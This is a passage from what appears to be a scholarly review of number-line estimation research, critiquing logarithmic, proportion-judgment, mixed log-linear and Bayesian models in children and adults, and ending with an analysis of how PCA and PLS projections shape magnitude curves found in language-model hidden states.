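The choice of test numbers could affect which curve fits better. Suppose children's estimates on a 0–1,000 line followed a one-cycle curve exactly, with a bias exponent of 0.3. At Opfer and Siegler's numbers, a fitted logarithm would have an R² of 0.90 and a straight line 0.91. At the numbers Slusser and colleagues used, the logarithm would have 0.78 and the line 0.94. With a small enough exponent, the logarithm would fit better than the line at Opfer and Siegler's numbers. Still, the test numbers can't explain everything.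 A line fitted to a one-cycle curve at Opfer and Siegler's numbers has an R² of at least 0.84, however small the exponent, but a line fitted to the estimates of the second graders they later corrected at 150 had an R² of only 0.72 before feedback. On the proportion account, those children must have been ignoring the upper end of the line.

Opfer and Thompson (2014), in *Numerical Estimation Under Supervision*, tested the sampling argument. They also suspected that another difference between the studies mattered. Slusser and colleagues had shown each child where the midpoint number goes before the task, explaining that it is half of the upper number. Opfer and Thompson gave 96 first and second graders a 0–1,000 line with one of the two sets of test numbers, and showed half of the children where 500 belongs.

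| Test numbers | Shown where 500 goes | R², logarithm | R², two cycles | Children better fitted by logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly low | No | 0.95 | 0.04 | 83% |
| Even | No | 0.83 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Mostly low | Yes | 0.83 | 0.81 | 58% |
| Even | Yes | 0.70 | 0.93 | 30% |

Opfer and Thompson conclude that the logarithm's good fit isn't an artifact of the test numbers, and that the two-cycle curve's good fit probably is an artifact of the instruction. The second conclusion is persuasive, because children who have just learned that 500 goes in the middle have a reference point there, and a two-cycle fit to their estimates is no evidence that they would have used a reference point unprompted. The first conclusion needs qualifying, because among children who got no help, spreading the test numbers evenly was enough to raise the two-cycle R² from 0.04 to 0.73 and lower the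 logarithm's from 0.95 to 0.83.

The classification of children in the table also compares the logarithm with only one of the proportion account's curves, the two-cycle curve. A child who doesn't use the midpoint should follow the one-cycle or the unbounded curve, and Opfer and Thompson included neither. They did fit a straight line, and it beat the two-cycle curve on the medians in all four conditions. This result is a more direct problem for Slusser and colleagues, because one of those conditions copied their procedure.

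### Number lines without an upper end

If the S shape comes from weighing a number against both ends of the line, it should disappear when one end is removed. Cohen and Blanc-Goldhammer tested this with undergraduates in 2011. On an ordinary line from 0 to 26, one- or two-cycle curves fitted the estimates of 45 of 52 students better than a straight line did, by AIC. The estimates also varied less near the reference points than between them.

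A different group of 52 students then did an unbounded version of the task. *Unbounding the mental number line* describes this version as giving only a starting point and the distance from 0 to 1. The participant drags a marker right to where a number such as 12 would be. The S-shaped errors disappeared. The average estimates curved slightly upwards, with an exponent of 1.11, so the students spaced large numbers a little too widely, the opposite of what a logarithmic readout would give. For numbers above five, the scatter grew in proportion to the number, as a linear code with scalar variability predicts.

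Cohen and Blanc-Goldhammer regard the unbounded task as a purer measure of how people represent whole numbers, but it seems to replace one strategy with another. More than half of the students appeared to work in blocks, moving to about ten and then starting again from there. This left repeating bumps in their estimates, and Cohen and Blanc-Goldhammer needed new curves, called scallop models, to describe them. The growing scatter can also be explained by errors in judging the length of the unit, which changed from trial to trial. A student who misjudged it by 10% would misplace 5 by half a unit and 20 by two units. Such errors would make the scatter proportional to the number even if the student knew every number exactly.

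Results from children conflict. Cohen and Sarnecka (2014), in *Children's number-line estimation shows development of measurement skills (not number representations)*, gave bounded and unbounded number-line tasks to children aged 3 to 8. On bounded lines, cyclical curves fitted best and the exponents changed with age. On unbounded lines, scallop models fitted best and the exponents stayed constant. Cohen and Sarnecka concluded that older children have learned to use the upper end of the line, which may require subtraction, and that their number representations haven't changed. For example, to place 70 on a 0–100 line, a child may need to work out that 30 remains.

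Kim and Opfer (2016), in *A Unified Framework for Bounded and Unbounded Numerical Estimation*, repeated the comparison with 86 children from kindergarten to second grade. When the line had no upper end, average errors rose on all three ranges, from 20% to 27% of the line on the largest, and estimates on the two smaller ranges became significantly more compressed. If trouble with the upper end caused the compression, removing that end should have straightened the estimates. A weighted sum of a line and a logarithm also outperformed the scallop models for every child on the unbounded lines. This result is easier to discount than the larger errors and stronger compression, because part of the margin may come from how Kim and Opfer set up the model comparison. They merged three scallop curves into one model with a weight and an exponent for each, and AICc penalises each parameter.

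They count against Cohen and Sarnecka's explanation more than against the proportion account. According to Slusser and colleagues, a child who has only the left end as a reference should follow an unbounded power function, which is more compressed than any of the cyclical curves. Their account therefore includes compressed estimates that proportion judgment cannot have produced.

### The charge of fitting noise

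In *The powers of noise-fitting* (2011), Opfer, Siegler and Young replied to Barth and Paladino that a wavy curve can fit best by following chance bumps in the data. In their reanalysis of earlier studies, a line or a logarithm was the best fit for over 90% of individual children. They also used leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each data point in turn, fits each curve to the rest and measures how well it predicts the missing point. A curve that has fitted noise should predict badly, and the logarithm and the line predicted better than the wavy curve.

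In *A sense of proportion* (2011), Barth, Slusser and colleagues replied that the earlier studies had few numbers near the upper end, where the proportion curves make their distinctive predictions. They also objected that Opfer, Siegler and Young had given the upper end even less weight by measuring errors as percentages of the correct value, so that placing 3 at 4 counts as an error of 33% but placing 90 at 91 as an error of about 1%. Opfer, Siegler and Young had also sorted the children into logarithmic and linear groups before cross-validating. Each held-out point had therefore already helped to choose the curve that was tested on it, which defeats the purpose of holding it out.

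Barth and colleagues reran the test on Barth and Paladino's data without sorting, using squared errors. For the 7-year-olds, the average squared error was 13.6 for the two-cycle curve, 15.5 for the straight line and 237 for the logarithm. In units of the 0–100 line, the typical error (the square root) was 3.7 for the two-cycle curve and 3.9 for the straight line, a difference of about a quarter of a unit. For the 5-year-olds, the average squared error was 26.4 for the unbounded power function, 27.9 for the one-cycle curve with a substitute upper number and 34.4 for the logarithm. This answers the objection that the curve fits better only because it follows noise, but the improvement over a line is slight.

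The proportion curves have an advantage when models are compared by parameter count, because each has one parameter, the bias exponent, while a line and a logarithm each have two. But a curve with one parameter can be more flexible than a curve with two. As the exponent grows from near 0, the one-cycle curve changes from almost flat to a straight diagonal and then to a sudden step at the midpoint, whereas a line stays straight at any slope and intercept. Opfer and Thompson point out that AICc does not account for this flexibility. It also does not account for the choice of reference points, which works like another parameter when the researcher chooses them for each child after seeing the data.

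The model is rigid in another respect. A one-cycle curve has to pass through the midpoint whatever the exponent, and a two-cycle curve has to pass through the quarter points as well. Neither can fit estimates that put 500 at 800 on a 0–1,000 line. The R² of 0.04 in Opfer and Thompson's experiment is the best evidence of this rigidity, since a curve that could fit anything would have fit better. The criticism that the model fits noise therefore applies less to any single curve than to the freedom to choose among several.

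The model's predictions beyond the fitted data have a mixed record. Estimates should vary least near the reference points, and they did among Cohen and Blanc-Goldhammer's students. But Slusser and colleagues found that 10-year-olds' errors ran in the opposite direction, with exponents of 1.24 and 1.40 on the two lines, which nobody had predicted. They suggest that older children may be overcorrecting for their earlier bias, but call this speculative. The model can fit the reversal because it allows exponents above 1, but it doesn't explain why the reversal happens.

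Feedback is a better test. Opfer, Siegler and Young reported that the bias exponent jumped after a single correction, and took this as support for a change of representation. Barth and colleagues replied that a correction gives the child a new reference point, which can happen at once and should improve estimates broadly. The formula only partly supports this reply. With an exponent of 0.5 and reference points at 0 and 1,000, a child would place 100 at 250 and 300 at 396. Adding a reference point at 150 moves 100 to 88, a large improvement, but moves 300 to 419, slightly further from its correct position. To produce the improvement Opfer and Siegler saw across the whole line, the correction would also have to change something else, for instance by getting a child who had ignored the upper end to start using it.

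### The bias exponent and the stored format

Slusser and colleagues warn against reading the bias exponent as a measure of how compressed a child's number scale is. Of 23 children whose estimates followed the same proportion curve on both lines, 21 had exponents closer to 1 on the familiar one. The lines were physically identical, so the difference must come from how the children handled the numbers. A stable mental scale would have given each child the same exponent on both lines. Marking a position may also add bias. *What Do Biased Estimates Tell Us About Cognitive Processing?* (Zax, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes similar errors when children and adults point to remembered locations in a bounded space, a task that involves no numbers.

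An S-shaped curve does not rule out a logarithmic code either. Matthews and Chesney observe that proportion judgment can produce nearly straight responses even from a compressed representation. Suppose a child stores the natural logarithm of each number and weighs the part against the remainder. For 10 on a 0–100 line, the stored values are 2.30 for the part and 4.50 for the remainder, so the child marks 10 at 34. The child marks 90 at 66 and 50 in the middle. Small numbers land too far right and large numbers too far left, so the responses do not follow a logarithmic function even though the stored magnitudes are logarithmic.

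## Mixed log-linear models and the meaning of the mixing weight

Many people's estimates lie somewhere between a straight line and a logarithm. Anobile, Cicchini and Burr (2012), in *Linear mapping of numbers onto space requires attention*, described such estimates by adding the two curves together. Their mixed log-linear model places a number N at

a·[(1 − λ)·N + λ·(Nmax/ln Nmax)·ln N]

where Nmax is the number at the right end of the line. The mixing weight, λ, is the logarithm's share of the sum, so 0 gives a straight line and 1 gives a pure logarithm. Multiplying ln N by Nmax/ln Nmax makes the two curves meet at the right end, and the scaling parameter a stretches or shrinks the whole curve.

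On a 0–100 number line with a = 1 and λ = 0.5, the linear component places 10 at 10 and the logarithmic component places it at 50, so the mixture places it at 30. For 90, the two components give 90 and 97.7, and the mixture gives about 94. A child who judged proportions with a bias exponent of 0.5 would place the same two numbers at 25 and 75. The mixture and proportion predictions therefore differ by 5 units at 10 and by about 19 at 90.

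Most of that gap closes once a is free to vary. A mixed curve fitted to the proportion-judging child's estimates for the multiples of 10 from 10 to 90 has a = 0.77, λ = 0.49 and an R² of 0.988.

| Number | Mixed curve, a = 1, λ = 0.5 | Proportion curve, exponent 0.5 | Mixed curve fitted to the proportion curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 23 |
| 50 | 67 | 50 | 51 |
| 90 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
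| 99 | 99 | 91 | 76 |

The fitted curve misses by only 3 units at 90 but by 15 at 99, because the proportion curve steepens towards the right end and the mixed curve cannot. Unless a study tests several numbers above 90, it will assign this child a mixing weight of about a half, even though the child's estimates involved no logarithm.

The model is a regression of the estimates on N and ln N with no constant term, and λ is another way of writing the ratio of the two coefficients. Dehaene and colleagues had used the same two terms to test for curvature in the Mundurucu placements. The idea that a person holds two codes and blends them is an interpretation of λ. The formula does not require it, so it needs evidence from outside the fit.

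### Eight versions of the task

John Opfer's group adopted the mixed model as a more flexible form of the log-to-linear shift, in which λ declines with age and experience. According to *Varieties of Numerical Estimation* (Qin, Kim and Opfer, 2017), Opfer, Thompson and Kim found in 2016 that the mixed model fitted estimates better than a mixture of cyclical power curves, whether or not children had first seen where the midpoint belongs. Kim and Opfer also found, when they compared number lines with and without an upper end, that λ predicted arithmetic scores but the rival models' parameters did not.

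Qin and colleagues tested 118 children from kindergarten to second grade and 40 adults on eight versions of the task. The numbers ran from 0 to 30 and appeared as numerals or dots, on lines with or without a marked upper end, and with or without information about where 15 belongs. The mixed model fit every age group's median estimates well, with R² from 0.93 to 1. The table shows the share of individuals for whom the mixed model had the best AICc.

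| Task | Not told where 15 goes | Told where 15 goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerals, upper end marked | 84% | 70% |
| Numerals, no upper end | 100% | 73% |
| Dots, upper end marked | 93% | 96% |
| Dots, no upper end | 100% | 96% |

The share averaged 88.84% across the eight tasks, and λ fell with age on all of them. λ was higher for dots than for numerals, and higher on lines without an upper end than on lines with one. Qin, Kim and Opfer (2024) conclude in *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation*, a fuller version of the study, that representations of magnitude play the largest part in the task.

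The two shares of 100% come from a comparison with the merged scallop model alone, and the other models compared with the mixed log-linear model were also mixtures of several curves. With 20 estimates and one parameter for the noise, the AICc penalty is 4.7 for a curve with one parameter, 7.5 for two and 10.7 for three. The mixed log-linear model has two parameters. A plain one-cycle curve has one, but it was not tested on its own, so a child who followed it could count for the proportion account only through a mixture with at least three. A lower AICc for the mixed model in these comparisons shows that it describes estimates well with few parameters across many tasks. It is weaker evidence against the simple proportion curves, which Slusser and colleagues had found to fit most older children.

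*More linear than log?* reports three experiments in which 3- to 5-year-olds placed sets of dots on a line. A linear model explained the data better overall, though not on every measure in every subgroup. In one experiment, the estimates scattered more as the number of dots grew, as expected from a linear code with scalar variability. These findings are another problem for the idea that λ declines from a logarithmic starting point, because λ should then be highest in preschoolers.

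### Simulated respondents with known codes

Cohen and Quinlan asked whether λ can recover a known code. They simulated respondents who placed the integers on a line from 0 to 50. Each respondent stored a number as its value raised to an exponent, plus noise. The exponents were 0.6 and 0.8 (compressive), 1 (linear), and 1.2 and 1.4 (expansive). The noise was normal with a fixed standard deviation, normal with scalar variability, or drawn from a gamma distribution, which never produces a value below zero.

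For each number, the simulation drew one stored value and multiplied it by a unit length, the distance on the line that the respondent uses for one unit. If the result lay on the line, it became the estimate. Otherwise the simulation drew again, up to 1,000 times, and if no result lay on the line, it used the nearer end as the estimate. Cohen and Quinlan repeated this 20 times per number and fitted the mixed log-linear model to the estimates. The table shows the fitted mixing weights for two of their unit lengths.

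| Noise, unit length | Exponent 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamma, 1 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Scalar, 1 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Fixed, 1 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Gamma, 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Scalar, 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

The mean r² for the expansive codes was 0.89, which would count as a good fit in most studies of children. Worse, the mixing weight rose as these codes became more expansive. With fixed noise and a unit length of 1, a code with an exponent of 0.6 and one with an exponent of 1.2 could both produce a weight of nearly a half, even though they bend in opposite directions. Cohen and Quinlan conclude that a log-linear pattern provides no information about the underlying representation.

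This happens because large stored values fall past the end of the line, at 50. With an exponent of 1.4 and a unit length of 1, the number 20 is stored as 66 on average, and 50 as 239. Every number above 16 overshoots on average. Estimates rise steeply up to that point but cannot go past 50, so the response function flattens.

How much this tells us about children depends on whether they behave like the simulated respondents, which redraw each estimate until it falls on the line. This assumption is doubtful, because a child who feels that a number lies beyond the end of the line seems more likely to mark the end than to think again. Suppose the line ends at 50 and a linear code stores 50 with a standard deviation of 7.5. Redrawing gives an average estimate of 44, while marking the end whenever the value overshoots gives 47, so redrawing doubles the shift.

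The fixed unit length matters more. A child who knows that the right end stands for 50 can shrink the scale to fit, but the simulated respondents never do. In two rows of the table, the code nearly fits anyway. At a unit length of 0.5 and an exponent of 1.2, the stored value of 50 averages 55, and both kinds of normal noise give a weight of zero, which is correct for an expansive code. The weight in these two rows also tracks the code's compression correctly across the four exponents from 0.6 to 1.2. The gamma noise still gives a weight of 0.61, but this noise is very large. If the logarithm in Cohen and Quinlan's formula for it is natural, its standard deviation at 50 is about 45% of the mean, more than twice the Weber fraction that Dehaene gives for adults.

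Cohen and Quinlan acknowledge that direct responses would mirror a noise-free code scaled to the line. Their results suggest that this exception is wider, since moderate noise did little harm when most values stayed on the line. The simulations show that a good log-linear fit doesn't imply a compressive code. The stronger conclusion, that λ carries no information, holds only for respondents whose scale extends past the end of the line or whose noise is very large. Individual marks could help identify these respondents, who should place many different numbers at or near the right end.

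Opfer's group can partly reply that mixing weights are higher on lines with no upper end to cut off large values. Such a line still stops at the edge of the screen, so some truncation could remain. The group later changed the space available for responses, following suggestions from Cohen's side of the dispute. Estimates were compressed both with and without an upper end, so truncation can't easily be the whole explanation.

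Cohen and Quinlan also simulated respondents who judged proportions, weighing a noisy value for the number against a noisy value for the remainder. The log-linear model fitted these data with a mean r² above 0.98. As the bias exponent rose from 0.6 to 1, the model's mixing weight λ fell from about 0.4 to almost zero, so for such respondents λ indirectly measures the bias exponent. The cyclical curves recovered the true exponents almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99. Cohen and Quinlan take this recovery as a reason to trust cyclical fits, but every respondent in that simulation used the strategy that the curves assume.

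### Averages over people and trials

A mixing weight between 0 and 1 can also arise when no single response combines the linear and logarithmic scales. Averaging mixed curves with the same scaling parameter gives another mixed curve, whose λ is the average of theirs. If six children in ten place numbers exactly on a straight line and the other four place them exactly on a logarithmic curve, their average curve has a λ of 0.4. A child who uses the line on 60% of trials and the logarithmic curve on the rest will, on average, produce the same result.

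Fitting each person separately, as Qin and colleagues did, removes the first problem but not the second. The choice between pooled and individual fits can also change which code fits better. In a number discrimination task, *Endogenous precision of the number sense* found that a logarithmic code fit slightly better when responses were pooled (by 2.1 units of BIC, a criterion similar to AIC), while a linear code fit better by 2.6 units when each person was fitted separately. In an estimation task, the logarithmic code fit better by more than 380 units, so the ambiguity does not affect every dataset.

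### Attention, earlier trials and noise

Anobile and colleagues introduced the model to study attention. Four graduate students saw a cloud of dots for about a quarter of a second and marked its number on a line that ran from one dot to 10, 30 or 100. Their estimates were nearly linear, and λ did not differ significantly from zero. When they also had to judge a pattern of coloured squares on each trial, λ rose sharply for all four. One interpretation is that people encode number logarithmically and attention normally corrects for this.

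Anobile and colleagues offered a second interpretation, based on people's tendency to give answers closer to the middle of the range when they are unsure. This tendency appears in judgments of almost any quantity. A Bayesian model describes it as a weighted average of the perceived value and a prior expectation, which here is the centre of the line. The noisier the perceived value, the more weight the centre gets.

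The curve then bends because larger numbers are noisier. *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding* (Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect on a line from 0 to 30. The prior is centred on 15 with a standard deviation of 9, and the noise variance is four times the number. For the number 6, the noise variance is 24, so the centre gets a weight of 24/(24 + 81), or 0.23, and the person places 6 at about 8. For 24, the noise variance is 96, so the centre gets a weight of 96/(96 + 81), or 0.54, and the person places 24 at about 19. The estimate for the larger number moves more than twice as far, and the resulting curve is almost indistinguishable from a log-linear one. In the attention experiment, the log-linear model had R² values from 0.84 to 0.99 and the Bayesian model from 0.95 to 0.98, so the quality of the fit could not decide between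 them.

Two years later, the same group tested whether estimates depend on the previous trial, which they should not under a fixed logarithmic code. In *Compressive mapping of number to space reflects dynamic encoding mechanisms*, Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2014) found that five adults gave higher estimates after a large number and lower ones after a small number. On average, each extra dot on the previous trial raised the estimate by 0.08 dots, or by 0.12 when the adults also did a second task. The following trial had no effect, which rules out many statistical artifacts. Data from 68 schoolchildren aged 8 to 11 showed a similar dependence on the previous trial.

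A constant pull towards earlier numbers would only flatten a straight line. The pull has to grow with the number to curve the line, and it did. It was close to zero for the smallest sets of dots and strongest in the middle and upper range. A model with one free parameter, the overall noise level, reproduced the compression. With the second task, where λ was 0.38, this model's AIC was 16.7, against 27.0 for the log-linear model. Without the second task, where λ was 0.11, the two models' AICs were level.

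Kim and Opfer (2015), in *Development of Numerosity Estimation*, replied that estimates were already compressed on the first trial, which no earlier trial could have influenced. On that trial, λ was 0.60 in one group of adults, 0.70 in another and 1.00 in children aged 5 and 6. The adults' weights then fell over the session, although accumulating influence from earlier trials should have raised them. The children showed no reliable pull towards the previous number, yet their λ stayed at 1 on nearly every trial. Compression therefore does not require dependence on earlier trials. The model in *Dynamics and development in number-to-space mapping* (2018) still includes a weak response to previous stimuli alongside a strong logarithmic component.

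The first-trial weights are hard to interpret because each person makes only one estimate on that trial. The curve is fitted across different people, and no individual has such a λ. Cicchini and colleagues later reanalysed a similar set of first trials from 5- and 6-year-olds, with dots, and found a λ of 1.85 when they allowed it to exceed 1. A mixture of 185% logarithm and minus 85% straight line cannot be interpreted as a blend of two codes; on a 0–30 line, such a curve peaks at about 19 and then falls. The pooled estimates were almost flat, and the logarithmic fit had an R² of 0.14. A weight of 1 may therefore reflect the limit imposed on the fit, and it can mean that children barely distinguished the larger numbers.

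Cicchini and colleagues also repeated the first-trial experiment with 78 adults. In their data and in the American adults' data, λ fell from about 0.7 on the first trial to about 0.2 on the ninth, and the scatter of the estimates fell with it. The correlation between λ and scatter across trials was 0.85 in one dataset and 0.92 in the other. If the centre of the visible line serves as the prior, the Bayesian account can explain the high λ on the first trial without any earlier trials, provided that people are less certain at the start.

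They then repeated the task without numbers. Participants placed coloured patches on a line that ran from peach to green, with random variation in hue that increased towards the green end. On the first trial λ was 0.98, although nobody supposes that people store these hues logarithmically. When the experimenters reversed the noise, the curve became expansive. This is the best evidence that λ can measure a gradient of uncertainty, because the experimenters set the gradient themselves and the curve changed with it.

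Numbers may still have a logarithmic code. The Bayesian account requires large numbers to be less certain, and Dotan and Dehaene (2016), in *On the Origins of Logarithmic Number-to-Position Mapping*, note that a logarithmic scale with constant noise would meet this requirement as well as a linear scale with scalar variability. Noise also leaves some of the differences in λ between people unexplained. *Children Are Not Just Noisy Adults*, a study of 80 adults and 80 children aged 4 to 7, found that internal noise accounted for some of the variation in λ among the children and none among the adults.

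### The timing of processing

Dotan and Dehaene tracked adults' fingers on a touchscreen as they moved towards a number's place on a 0–40 line. The final positions were essentially linear, but partway through the movement the finger positions had a logarithmic component. In an earlier experiment, this component lasted from about 550 to 1,050 milliseconds after the number appeared. Dotan and Dehaene first took it as a sign of a second, approximate code for quantity.

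The later experiments gave a simpler explanation. People process small numbers faster, so their fingers turn towards the target sooner. At any moment, the paths for small numbers have therefore spread further apart than the paths for large ones, which looks logarithmic. When Dotan and Dehaene lined up the paths by the moment each finger began to turn, the logarithmic component disappeared. A second task increased both how much earlier fingers turned for small numbers and the size of the logarithmic component, which offers another explanation for the effect of attention.

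Candia, Deprez and colleagues (2015), in *Fast or Slow?*, found a related pattern in finished responses. Students who answered slowly placed both dots and number words linearly on a 0–130 line. Fast answers were compressed for dots, but for number words up to 100 they curved in the opposite direction, which a single logarithmic code for both would not predict.

Faster responses to small numbers do not explain all logarithmic placements. Dotan and Dehaene describe exceptions in children and in a patient with a brain injury. But they accept that logarithmic placements can occur without a logarithmic scale, even though Dehaene had been a leading proponent of inferring the scale from the placements.

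### What λ predicts

The remaining argument for reading λ as a property of the mind is that it predicts other things. In Qin and colleagues' study, people's λ on one task correlated with their λ on the others. Among the tasks without a midpoint, the correlation was 0.70 between the two numeral tasks and 0.54 between the two dot tasks, but only 0.35 to 0.49 between a numeral task and a dot task. If people used a general code for magnitude, we would expect these correlations to differ less. Age must also contribute to these correlations, since the participants ranged from kindergartners to adults and λ fell with age on every task.

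The link to arithmetic is harder to attribute to age. After controlling for age, Qin and colleagues found correlations between λ and addition scores of −0.17 to −0.40, and slightly weaker ones for subtraction. The strongest correlation accounts for 16% of the variation that remains after this control. The parameters of rival models predicted arithmetic only occasionally. The control for age is somewhat rough, because the sample had nobody between second grade and adulthood. Findings also conflict on which tasks are related to arithmetic. *The Importance of NLE for Arithmetics* cites two studies in which estimates on lines with an upper end were related to arithmetic but estimates on lines without one were not.

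Even a dependable correlation would not show that λ measures a format. If someone follows the mixed model with a = 1, their error on a number N is λ times the gap between the pure logarithm and the straight line at N, so halving λ halves every error. In that case λ is average error in other units, and one would expect children who place numbers inaccurately to do worse at arithmetic whatever the source of their errors. Percent absolute error already measures plain inaccuracy, and Gross, Gross and colleagues analysed it alongside the log-to-linear and cyclical measures in *A Comparison of Methods for Assessing Performance*. An informative test would check whether λ still predicts arithmetic among children with the same average error. Predicting arithmetic better than the bias exponent does is a much easier test, because that exponent is unstable from one line to another.

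A surprising prediction that proves correct is stronger evidence than a correlation of this kind. In *Dynamics vs. Development in Numerosity Estimation*, Kim and Opfer used their model with trial-to-trial effects to identify conditions in which children should estimate better than adults, and their experiment confirmed the prediction. This supports the whole model, including its rule for how one trial affects the next. Before counting the result as evidence for a logarithmic code, researchers would need to test, under the same conditions, a rival model that replaces the logarithm with growing uncertainty and a central prior.

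## How projections and probe targets shape the curve found in a language model

A language model's response function depends partly on the projection the researcher chooses, because the model doesn't mark positions on a line itself. AlQuabeh and colleagues projected the hidden states of the same six models in two ways and got two very different sets of curves.

### Number groups around powers of ten

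AlQuabeh and colleagues worked with groups of numbers: 1 to 20, and 40 numbers around each higher power of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. For each sampled number x, the prompt gave three copying examples in the form "a=a, b=b, c=c" and ended with "x=". They took the hidden state at the last equals sign, where the model is about to copy x, and kept only the numbers the model copied correctly. They projected these hidden states onto one dimension, used a rank correlation to check that the projection kept the numbers in order, and averaged the positions within each group.

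Their scaling rate index is the factor by which the steps between neighbouring group means grow. The fit looks for the constants c and r that bring c·r^i closest to the i-th step, in squared error, and r is the index. In a linear code the steps from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 90, 900 and 9,000, so the index is 10. In a logarithmic code the steps are equal and the index is 1. (The paper also describes fitting the group means themselves, but only the version with steps gives 1 for a logarithm.)

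An index between 1 and 10 corresponds to a power code. If the exponent is p, the number 10^i sits at 10^(p·i), and each step is 10^p times as long as the one before. The exponent is therefore the base-10 logarithm of the index. An index of 2.62 means an exponent of 0.42, which is slightly more compressed than a square root. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe any index above 1 as preserving the original spacing up to a scaling factor, but this is true only when the index is 10.

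When the index is below 1, the steps shrink as the numbers grow. With an index of 0.54, all numbers above 100 would fit into a space 1.2 times as long as the step from 10 to 100.

### Two projections of the same models

PCA needed no target, and PLS used the numbers rather than their logarithms as its target. For PCA, the paper reports the layer where the first component explained the most variance, and for PLS, the layer with the highest R².

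| Model | PCA layer | PCA index | PLS layer | PLS index | PLS index as a power exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3 | 0.83 | 5 | 2.62 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | 0.54 | 1 | 4.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 0.58 | 17 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 1.05 | 7 | 14.87 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.14 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 1.33 | 6 | 1.93 | 0.29 |

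With PCA, every model looks logarithmic or more compressed, since the largest index, 1.33, corresponds to an exponent of only 0.12. With PLS, the models range from almost logarithmic to slightly expansive. Five of the six PLS exponents are still well below 1, so AlQuabeh and colleagues overstate the difference when they conclude that only PCA shows systematic compression.

For every model, the two columns use different layers as well as different projections, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from PCA and how much from the change of layer. Pythia has the lowest PCA index, at layer 8, and the second-highest PLS index, at layer 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues caution against reading too much into the single layer they report.

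Each fit also uses very few points, one mean per group. Because the fit minimises squared error, the longest steps affect it most, and in a nearly linear code the last step covers almost the whole length. For example, in a linear code with groups from 10 to 1,000,000, moving the mean of the group at 100,000 by 3% of the total length changes the index from 10 to about 15 or about 7, depending on the direction. Mistral's index of 14.87 has a standard deviation of 8.28 over repeated runs, so a linear code's index of 10 is well within one standard deviation of it.

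The raw target raises the PLS index. PLS weights each hidden state by how far its number lies from the average. With groups of equal size from 10 to 1,000,000, the average is about 185,000. The numbers near a million are about 815,000 above it and all the others are below it, so the PLS direction is roughly the one that separates the numbers near a million from the rest. The last step tends to be long along that direction.

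### Letter strings, birth years and populations

Longer numbers usually take more tokens, so AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random letter strings of matching token length. For PLS, they gave each string a value by reading its letters as base-26 digits. Numbers lined up better than strings. The first principal component explained 31% to 60% of the variance for numbers and 16% to 24% for strings.

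The scaling rate index does not separate numbers from letter strings. For letter strings, it ranged from 0.16 to 1.21 with PCA and from 0.88 to 1.62 with PLS. In Pythia, the PCA index was 0.54 for numbers and 0.53 for strings, and both projections kept their items largely in order, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.89. An index near or below 1 is therefore not evidence of magnitude encoding, because strings that only increase in length produce it too.

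The strings' base-26 values grow even faster with length than numbers do with each added digit. If the target could make PLS stretch any set of hidden states, the strings' index should have been very large, but in five of the six models it was below 1. PLS can lengthen the last step only as far as the hidden states allow, and those for numbers evidently allow more than those for letters. This is some evidence that the hidden states for numbers contain a direction less compressed than the one PCA finds.

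In a second experiment, AlQuabeh and colleagues asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of places. They took the hidden state at the question mark and trained PLS to predict the correct answer from it. For birth years in Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was 0.84 and the index 0.50, which they interpret as high compression. The other three combinations of model and task had rank correlations of 0.03, 0.62 and 0.63, and they discount the index in those cases because the order was so poor. By that standard, the PCA index for Llama-3.1-8B in the first experiment should be discounted too, because its rank correlation was 0.41.

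The value of 0.50 means something different for birth years than it would for powers of ten. AlQuabeh and colleagues divided the data into four "equally sized" groups between the smallest answer and the largest. If that means equal spans of years, a linear code has an index of 1, and a logarithmic code over the years 1600 to 2000 has an index of 0.95. If it means equal numbers of people, the recent groups are closer together, because most celebrities in such a database were born recently. For example, group averages of 1850, 1930, 1970 and 1990 are 80, 40 and 20 years apart, and a perfectly linear code would score 0.50.

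### Distances along a curved path

Both PLS and PCA can distort the spacing of the points. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more because, they argue, PLS distorts the spacing to fit its target, while PCA has no target and so retains the relative spacing. But PCA preserves distances only if one keeps all its components, which just rotates the points. Keeping one component flattens the points onto a line and shortens any part of the path that runs at an angle to that line.

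Suppose the group means from 10 to 1,000,000 are one unit apart along a path, as they would be in a logarithmic code, and the path runs straight for three steps, then turns at a right angle for two. The first principal component explains 83% of the variance. When projected onto it, the first three steps are each 0.89 units long and the last two are each 0.45, so the scaling rate index is 0.84 instead of 1. LLaMA-2-7B had an index of 0.83, and its first component explained only 60% of the variance, so a turn in the path is at least as plausible an explanation as a code more compressed than a logarithm. A coiled path could make numbers look compressed even if they were evenly spaced along it, because points far apart along the coil can be separated by a short straight-line distance.

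Language models store some quantities on curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, and found that it represents the running character count on curves in a few dimensions. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for such curves in four tasks, one of which involved numeric magnitude. They found one-dimensional curves when the quantity could be computed from the token itself, but higher-dimensional or incoherent layouts when the task required combining information from several positions or extracting meaning.

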